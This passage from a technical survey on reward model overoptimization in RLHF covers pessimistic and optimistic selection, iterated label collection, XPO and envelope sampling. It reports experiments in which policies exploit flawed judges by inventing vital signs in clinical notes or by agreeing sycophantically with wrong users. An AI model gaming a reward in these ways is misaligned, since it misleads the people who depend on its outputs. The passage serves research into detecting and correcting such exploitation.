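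Since the χ² penalty can't distinguish between responses with the same score, *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) gives each response its own penalty, based on how unusual it looks. This reverses curiosity, a reinforcement learning method that rewards an agent for reaching states it predicts badly.

The method trains a small network, without labels, on the language model's own answers to GSM8K training questions to predict the reward model's activations at one layer. The network should predict well on typical responses and badly on unusual ones. At selection time, the method subtracts a multiple of the squared prediction error from r̂ and returns the response with the highest result.

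They tested it on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with OASST as r̂. Each cell shows the best accuracy at any N, followed by the accuracy at N = 512.

| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| r̂ alone | 79.3% → 71.5% | 11.5% → 8.5% | 17.3% → 1.7% |
| r̂ minus the penalty | 82.6% → 81.1% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 18.5% → 11.0% |
| The penalty alone | 81.3% → 80.3% | 13.6% → 11.9% | 22.9% → 22.1% |

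The penalty prevented most of the decline on GSM8K, and it also helped on the two harder sets, even though the network was trained only on GSM8K questions. On those sets, however, the best rule was to return the most typical response without using r̂, so the improvement there came from relying less on a bad reward model.

Formatting may account for some of the effect. In one example from the paper, a long, wrong answer that ignored the required format fell from near the top of 1,000 responses to 996th with the penalty. Many BIG-Bench Hard questions are multiple choice, so an accuracy of 1.7% is worse than guessing and suggests that r̂ gave high scores to answers the grader couldn't parse.

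When the network learned to predict the outputs of a random network instead of the activations, as in a common version of curiosity, accuracy on GSM8K at N = 512 was 74.9%, compared with 81.0% at the same penalty weight. Larger predictors fit the activations more closely, with about half the training loss, but had slightly lower final accuracy. Yu and colleagues attribute this to larger predictors also predicting unusual responses well.

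They prove that the penalty helps in a simplified model where responses are normally distributed vectors and r̂ equals the true reward plus a spurious component in directions absent from the training data. If the true reward and the spurious component have equal variance, best-of-N obtains 71% of the highest true reward available among the samples, while the penalized rule's share approaches 100% as N grows. But the true reward under best-of-N keeps rising in this model, so the model doesn't explain the declines in the table. Outside this model, nothing ensures that the penalty is at least as large as the reward error, which the earlier guarantees for pessimism require.

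### Whether squared error is too coarse

Huang and colleagues acknowledge that average squared error may not be the tightest measure of a reward model, which would make their bounds too pessimistic. Sriraman and Block (2026) develop this objection in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*. Best-of-N uses only the order of the scores, whereas squared error also depends on their scale.

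They replace squared error with pairwise error, roughly the chance that r̂ and r disagree about which of two responses from the reference policy is better. They judge a policy by its win rate, the chance that its response beats one from the reference policy, with ties counting as half. By these measures, best-of-N with a well-chosen N is optimal up to a logarithmic factor, and its regret is of order √(C* × pairwise error). The problems where best-of-N fails under average reward rely on rare responses with unusually high rewards. Such responses hardly affect the win rate, because a win counts the same whatever the margin.

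A large N still does damage. In the running example, the pairwise error is only 0.002, but best-of-5,000 almost always returns b, which loses to a. To fix this, Sriraman and Block propose choosing at random from the top N/M responses, with M held fixed. With M = 10 and N = 5,000, the rule picks one of the top 500, of which about five are b, so it returns b about 1% of the time. Increasing N doesn't change that figure. Sriraman and Block also prove that the χ² sampler's regret in win rate can be larger than this rule's by any factor, even when both are optimally tuned.

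A policy with a good win rate can still have serious failures, though. If a policy matches the reference policy except that 1% of its responses are disastrous, its win rate falls only from 50% to 49.5%. Low pairwise error likewise does not limit regret in average reward. Win rate is a reasonable standard for choosing between chat responses of similar quality, but average reward is better when a rare bad response is very harmful.

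## Up to 2026: collecting new labels where the policy goes

Penalties and cautious selection limit the damage a wrong reward model can do, but they don't correct it. Developers can do that if people are still available to judge outputs. They optimize the policy against r̂, sample responses from the new policy, have people label them, refit r̂ and start again. This loop is called iterated RLHF, and DAgger is its counterpart for imitation learning. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (Xiong, Dong and colleagues, 2023) reports that Anthropic and Meta typically repeated the loop about once a week for their early chat models.

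### Overrated and underrated actions

Add a third action, c, to the running example. It is the best of the three, but the reward model underrates it.

| Action | Probability under D | True reward r | r̂ at the start | r̂ after one round | r̂ after many rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.998 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| b | 0.001 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| c | 0.001 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Assume that labels are exact and that refitting changes only the scores of labelled actions. The first policy always picks b, so the first label corrects b's score. With samples from D, this would have taken a thousand labels on average. The second policy picks a, and the label confirms that a is worth 0.9. Every later policy also picks a, so nobody labels c, and the regret stays at 0.1 however many rounds the developers run.

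The optimized policy favors actions that the reward model overrates and avoids those it underrates, so new labels go mostly to the overrated ones. A KL penalty keeps some probability on c, but at β = 0.1, once b's score is right, the penalized policy picks c only about twice in 100,000 tries, over 50 times less often than D does. The optimized policy is therefore a worse source of labels than the original data for finding underrated actions.

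Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024) prove in *Exploratory Preference Optimization* that drawing responses only from the current policy can delay learning for an exponentially long time. They study online DPO, which draws two responses from the current policy in each round, labels the better one and refits the policy to all comparisons so far. In their example, the two possible responses have rewards of 1 and 1/2, and the reference policy gives the better one with probability e^(−1/(8β)). For β = 0.01, this is about four in a million.

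Nearly every new label then compares two copies of the worse response, whose value is already known, so it provides no information. In the proof, the algorithm may keep its starting policy when the data favour no other. With probability about 37%, online DPO makes no progress for the first ½ · e^(1/(8β)) rounds, or about 134,000 in this case, and its penalized regret stays at 1/8 or more throughout.

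### Trying responses that might be better

The standard solution is optimism, which scores each action by the highest reward it could plausibly have. If we add the uncertainty term from the section on pessimism instead of subtracting it, the unlabelled action c scores 0.5 + 1 = 1.5. The policy would then try c, and the label would show that it is worth 1. If c were worthless, its score would drop after labelling and the policy would go back to a. Optimism therefore corrects both underestimates and overestimates, but it has to try every action that could plausibly be the best.

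Nobody can count samples for each possible response of a language model. Xie and colleagues' algorithm, XPO, gets a similar effect by adding one term to the DPO loss:

1. Start with the reference policy and an empty dataset.
2. Draw a prompt, one response from the current policy and one response ỹ from the reference policy.
3. Have a person or another model say which response is better, and add the comparison to the dataset.
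4. Choose as the next policy the π that minimizes α · Σ log π(ỹ) + (DPO loss on all comparisons so far), where the sum is over all the reference responses drawn so far.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for T rounds, then return whichever policy did best on validation data.

For a comparison in which y⁺ beat y⁻, the DPO loss is −log σ(g), where σ(g) = 1/(1 + e^(−g)) and

g = β · log(π(y⁺)/π_ref(y⁺)) − β · log(π(y⁻)/π_ref(y⁻)).

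The new term favours policies that make the reference policy's usual responses less likely. The KL-penalized optimum satisfies β · log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) = r(y) − β · log Z, where β · log Z is the highest penalized reward that any policy can achieve. A policy that gives a familiar response a low probability therefore implies that Z is large, so a better response must be available. The term thus makes XPO optimistic, since XPO picks a policy that implies a high achievable reward from among those that fit the comparisons about equally well.

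In the two-response example, comparing the worse response with itself gives every policy the same DPO loss. The extra term breaks the tie in favour of the policy that mostly gives the other response, so XPO tries that response in the second round.

Xie and colleagues prove that with a suitable α, and with probability at least 1 − δ, XPO satisfies

penalized regret ≤ k · (V + R) · e^(2R) · √(C_cov · ln(|Π|T/δ) · ln²T / T).

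Here k is a constant, R is the largest possible reward, |Π| is the number of policies in the class, and V is an upper limit on |β · log(π/π_ref)|. The class must contain the penalized optimum. C_cov, called coverability, is the all-policy coverage coefficient under the best possible data distribution. The algorithm doesn't need that distribution as an input, and the reference policy may be far from it. In the two-response example, C_cov is at most 2, because if the data were split evenly between the responses, no policy could give either response more than twice its share of the data.

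The bound has no factor of e^(1/β), but it grows exponentially with the range of rewards. If R and V both rise from 1 to 3, the number of labels needed grows by a factor of about 27,000. Xie and colleagues attribute this to the Bradley-Terry model, in which choices reveal little about large gaps in reward. The optimization in step 4 is also non-convex, and they expect it to get harder as β shrinks.

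They tested XPO on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with three large rounds of data. The table gives scores on two chat benchmarks.

| | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 9.1 | 9.4 |
| DPO, one round | 23.3 | 19.2 |
| DPO, three rounds | 27.3 | 24.9 |
| XPO, three rounds | 29.4 | 27.2 |

XPO's lead of about two points is smaller than the reported variation of three to four points between random seeds. The test also used a simplified version of XPO, which drew both responses from the current policy and set α to zero in the last round. The results are stronger evidence for repeated collection than for the optimistic term.

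### Choosing the second response for its information

Xiong and colleagues explore with a second policy instead of a bonus. In each round, the main policy maximizes the fitted reward minus a KL penalty, and a second policy supplies the other response in each comparison. If the existing data already cover the difference between the best policy and the reference policy, the second policy can be the reference policy. Otherwise, it is the policy whose features differ most from the main policy's in directions that earlier comparisons covered poorly. This method uses the same measure of coverage as pessimistic maximum likelihood, but to find uncertainty instead of avoiding it. A limit on the second policy's KL divergence from the main policy ensures that the extra information justifies the divergence.

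For rewards that are linear in d known features, they prove that about d · log d rounds bring the penalized regret of at least one main policy below ε. The total number of labels is of order

d² · κ²/ε²,

up to logarithms, where κ is the factor from the earlier section on comparisons that grows with the range of rewards. No initial coverage is necessary. The number of rounds is limited because labelling a poorly covered direction makes it well covered, and d features have only d independent directions. With ten features, κ = 10 and ε = 0.1, the formula gives a million labels, so the result is mainly of theoretical interest for reward models with thousands of features.

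Neural networks also have no simple formula for this uncertainty. In their larger experiment, Xiong and colleagues therefore use best-of-N as the second policy, so the second response is the highest-scoring of eight samples from the main policy. They report that Anthropic compared models from different stages of training, and that Meta also varied the sampling temperature.

### New samples with and without new labels

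Researchers often call a method online if it samples from the current policy during training, even when a fixed reward model scores every sample. These samples can't correct r̂, which gives b a score of 1 no matter how often the policy produces b.

Fresh samples do help with another problem, which *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) analyses. DPO learns only from a fixed set of comparisons, so its loss doesn't directly limit the probability of responses outside that set. Suppose the reference policy gives each of two equally good responses half the time and never gives a third. A policy that gives the first two 5% of the time each and the third 90% of the time has the same DPO loss as the reference policy, because the loss depends only on the relative probabilities of the first two.

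Song and colleagues show that the problem remains even if the rewards implied by the policy are nearly right in absolute terms. At β = 0.1, underestimating the rewards of both familiar responses by 0.01 leaves 9.5% of the probability for the third. They prove that DPO needs all-policy coverage for a guarantee. A method that computes the KL penalty on samples from its own policy needs coverage only of policies within a KL divergence of 2R/β from the reference policy, where R bounds the size of the modelled reward. This requirement is weaker than DPO's but still hard to meet, because for R = 1 and β = 0.1 the limit is 20, which allows some responses to become e^20, or about 500 million, times as likely.

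HyPO adds a KL penalty on unlabelled samples from the current policy to the DPO loss. On Reddit summaries with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, it raised the win rate judged by GPT-4 from 44.4% to 50.5% and cut the KL divergence from 69 to 49. Standard reinforcement learning with a separate reward model still had a higher win rate.

Xiong and colleagues compared all three kinds of training on a 3-billion-parameter model, using a 13-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward. Each kind of training used about 77,000 true labels in total.

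| Method | Source of comparisons | True reward, familiar prompts | True reward, new kinds of prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Starting model, true labels | 2.15 | 1.71 |
| Multi-step RSO | New samples, labelled by a fitted r̂ | 2.59 | 2.41 |
| Iterated DPO | 25,000 true labels at the start, 52,000 on later policies | 2.67 | 2.46 |

Iterated label collection did best, but on familiar prompts, fresh samples scored by a fitted reward model achieved about 85% of iterated collection's gain over DPO. Most of the advantage in this experiment therefore came from fresh sampling rather than from correcting the reward. True labels should matter more under further optimization, where Gao and colleagues found that fitted reward models fail.

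### What remains after several rounds

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested whether repeating the loop eliminates overoptimization. They trained a 410-million-parameter policy for four rounds against reward models with 70 or 160 million parameters. In each round, a 7-billion-parameter reward model labeled comparisons on 1,000 prompts. The KL penalty was very weak (β = 0.0001), so it did little to keep the policy from exploiting errors.

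The true reward rose and the reward models became harder to exploit, but for most methods the gains shrank after the third round. Slight overoptimization remained after the fourth round under every design tested.

The most important choice was how to use old comparisons. Fitting each new reward model to the data from all rounds worked far better than using only the latest data or a fixed-size sample from every round. The running example suggests why. After the first correction, the policy always picks a, so the latest data contain only a. A reward model fitted to those data alone has no evidence against b and may overrate it again, in which case the policy would return to b.

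Wolf and colleagues also varied the policy's starting point in each round. Restarting from the original model was robust, though it discards the progress of earlier rounds. Policies that continued from the previous round often failed to recover from early overoptimization. Correcting the reward model doesn't immediately correct a policy that has already learned to exploit it, especially if the policy has stopped producing other kinds of responses.

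### Envelope sampling

Each round of iterated RLHF requires new labels and another training run. Dandapanthula and colleagues ask which outputs experts should label when there is only one round of labelling before the final training run. The developer starts with a cheap judge, j, such as a language model with a scoring rubric, and chooses a distribution ρ. Experts label n outputs drawn from ρ. The developer uses these labels to turn j into a better reward, r̂, and then optimizes the original model against r̂.

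Their regret bound is the one described earlier for a fixed reward model, with ρ in place of D:

penalized regret ≤ C(ρ) · (variance of r̂ − r over ρ)/(2β).

The variance measures how well the correction worked on the kind of outputs the experts labelled. The coverage factor C(ρ) is the largest ratio π_f(y)/ρ(y) over all outputs y and all rewards f that the developer considers possible, where π_f is the KL-penalized optimal policy for f. This set of rewards must contain r, r̂ and every blend of the two.

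The ρ with the smallest coverage factor is the envelope, which gives each output y a probability proportional to m(y), the highest probability that any π_f gives to y. By definition, m(y) ≤ C(ρ) · ρ(y) for every output. Summing over all outputs shows that C(ρ) is at least the sum of the m(y), and the envelope attains this minimum. The same argument shows that C_cov in XPO's bound is the sum over responses of the highest probability that any policy in the class gives each one.

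To calculate m(y), Dandapanthula and colleagues assume that the possible rewards differ from j by a function whose standard deviation under π_j is at most M and whose range is at most S. The reward that makes y most likely raises the score of y alone, by as much as these limits allow. If p is the probability of y under π_j, the largest possible increase is

s = min(M/√(p(1 − p)), S),

and it multiplies the odds of y by e^(s/β). Therefore

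m(y) = p/(p + (1 − p) · e^(−s/β)).

The formula needs only the probabilities from a model trained against the uncorrected judge. In the three-action example with β = 0.1, M = 1 and S = 1.5, the share of labels that each action receives depends on where the samples come from:

| Source of labels | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original distribution D | 99.8% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Judge-optimized policy π_j | 99.7% | 0.27% | 0.002% |
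| Envelope | 34% | 34% | 33% |

Envelope sampling finds the underrated action c as well as the overrated action b, because it covers every policy that could be optimal.

One way to sample from the envelope is to draw outputs from π_j and accept each with probability proportional to m(y)/p, which favours rare outputs. The other is to train a model on j plus a bonus of β · log(m(y)/p), which lies between 0 and S and is another form of optimism.

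### How many labels the envelope saves

Dandapanthula and colleagues count labels in their earlier problem with many rare, overrated outputs. Here K bad outputs share a total probability of p equally. A label corrects only the output it belongs to. Given strong enough optimization, they prove the following:

- With samples from the original model, the number of labels needed is at least of order (K/p) · log K.
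- With envelope samples, 2(K + 1) · ln(K/δ) labels correct every bad output with probability at least 1 − δ.
- No distribution can do better than order K · log K.

For K = 1,000, p = 0.001 and 95% confidence, sampling from the original model still leaves at least about 12 bad outputs uncorrected after 1.8 million labels. About 20,000 envelope samples are enough to correct them all, and no distribution can reliably do so with fewer than about 1,900. The logarithm appears because samples repeat, so finding the last few unlabelled outputs takes many draws.

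Their first experiment used a 4-billion-parameter model that writes clinical notes from transcripts of doctors' appointments. The judge scored notes for completeness, so it overrated notes with invented vital signs. Another language model, GPT-5.6 Terra, stood in for expert physicians. The researchers used eight labelled notes to revise the judge's rubric, then trained the note-writing model against the new version.

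Before training, 1.6% of notes contained three or more invented vital signs. When the eight notes came from the original model, that share rose to 19.8% after 128 training updates, and the quality score fell from 0.651 to 0.563. With envelope samples, the share was 1.0% and the quality score 0.658. In one pair of rewritten rubrics, both versions warned against inventing measurements, but only the envelope version gave zero points for vital signs to any note with a fabricated set of numbers.

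The second experiment tested sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user who is wrong. A 27-billion-parameter model answered trivia questions after the user had suggested a wrong answer, and the judge rewarded agreement with the user. The model chose only between the right answer and the user's, so the researchers could compute the effect of optimization exactly. Optimization against the uncorrected judge at β = 0.25 raised the model's error rate from 3.1% to 37.7%.

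The table compares three sources of labels. The clinical results are from a shorter run of 64 updates.

| Source of labels | Clinical notes with 3+ invented vital signs (of 192) | Clinical quality score | Trivia error after 256 labels | Draws needed to label all 116 trivia answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 29 | 0.589 | 33.5% | Over 14,000 |
| Judge-optimized model | 1 | 0.680 | 4.8% | 1,055 |
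| Envelope | 4 | 0.666 | 2.1% | 450 |

Most of the benefit came from labelling what the optimized model produces, as iterated RLHF already does. On the clinical notes, the envelope's extra weighting didn't help, and notes from the judge-optimized arm had fewer unsupported claims. The formula suggests this is because long texts usually have probabilities far below e^(−S/β). When every output does, m(y)/p is almost the same for all of them, so the envelope is nearly identical to π_j. In this experiment, the two methods had 17 of their 24 selected notes in common.

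The weighting matters more when the judge overrates some outputs much more than others. In a simulation with four bad outputs that the judge scored at 8, 5, 3 and 1.5, the judge-optimized model produced mostly the first, so labeling its outputs corrected only that score and regret stayed above 3.4. Envelope sampling brought regret below 0.2 with 64 labels. Further rounds of ordinary iteration would presumably have found the other three in turn, each requiring another training run.

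The envelope's guarantee also requires M and S to be large enough that the true reward lies within the assumed distance of the judge. Dandapanthula and colleagues acknowledge that this is usually impossible to verify.

### Searching for a simulator's errors

For learned simulators, Dann and colleagues train a separate policy to find the errors that other policies could exploit. This policy is trained to maximize the gap between its value in the simulator and its value in the real environment, while the simulator is trained to minimize the largest such gap.

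Dann and colleagues prove that searching over all policies for the largest gap is equivalent to an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. The reward is the simulator's error at each step, as measured by a critic function. The policy that maximizes this reward leads to the states where errors matter most. The developer collects real data in those states, refits the simulator and repeats. They also prove that this process converges.

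Ordinary iteration finds only errors that make a policy look good. This method searches for errors in either direction, so it can also find places where the simulator is too pessimistic. On continuous control tasks, it reduced prediction error by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2 in the regions that matter for choosing a policy, and policies trained entirely in the simulator came close to the best real performance. The paper proposes the same approach for reward models, where each error the search finds would need a human label to confirm it.

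### Cost, labeller error and the risks of exploring

New labels are expensive. Xiong and colleagues report that Meta started from 1.5 million public comparisons for Llama 2 and collected another 1.4 million during training. Eight labelled notes were enough in the clinical experiment only because the editor could turn them into general rules. If each label corrects a single output, as in the theory, the number of labels needed grows with the number of distinct errors.

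New labels also can't correct an error that the labellers share. In a larger experiment by Xiong and colleagues, a 7-billion-parameter model trained for three rounds on labels from a reward model that may favour long answers. It then beat GPT-4 in 30.5% of comparisons, or 24.2% after a correction for length. More rounds make the policy better at earning whatever the labeller rewards, including length if the labeller favours it.

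Exploration can also do harm. A labeller can reject a bad piece of text before any user sees it, but a robot has to perform an action, and a patient has to take a drug, before anyone learns the result. Optimism increases this risk because it favours actions whose value is uncertain. Where trying a bad action is dangerous, pessimism may be preferable even though it leaves good actions undiscovered.

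Finding a good response among a vast number of unrelated ones remains hard however the labels are chosen. Both exploring and offline algorithms fail on Chen and Jiang's tree, which has a single slightly better leaf. XPO's guarantee has the same limit. If the policy class is unrestricted, then for each possible response it contains a policy that puts all its probability on that response, so C_cov equals the number of responses, which is about 10^470 for 100 tokens. XPO succeeds quickly in the two-response example because there is only one alternative to try. With long text, it can succeed quickly only if the policy class excludes most alternatives in advance or if labels on some responses are informative about many others.
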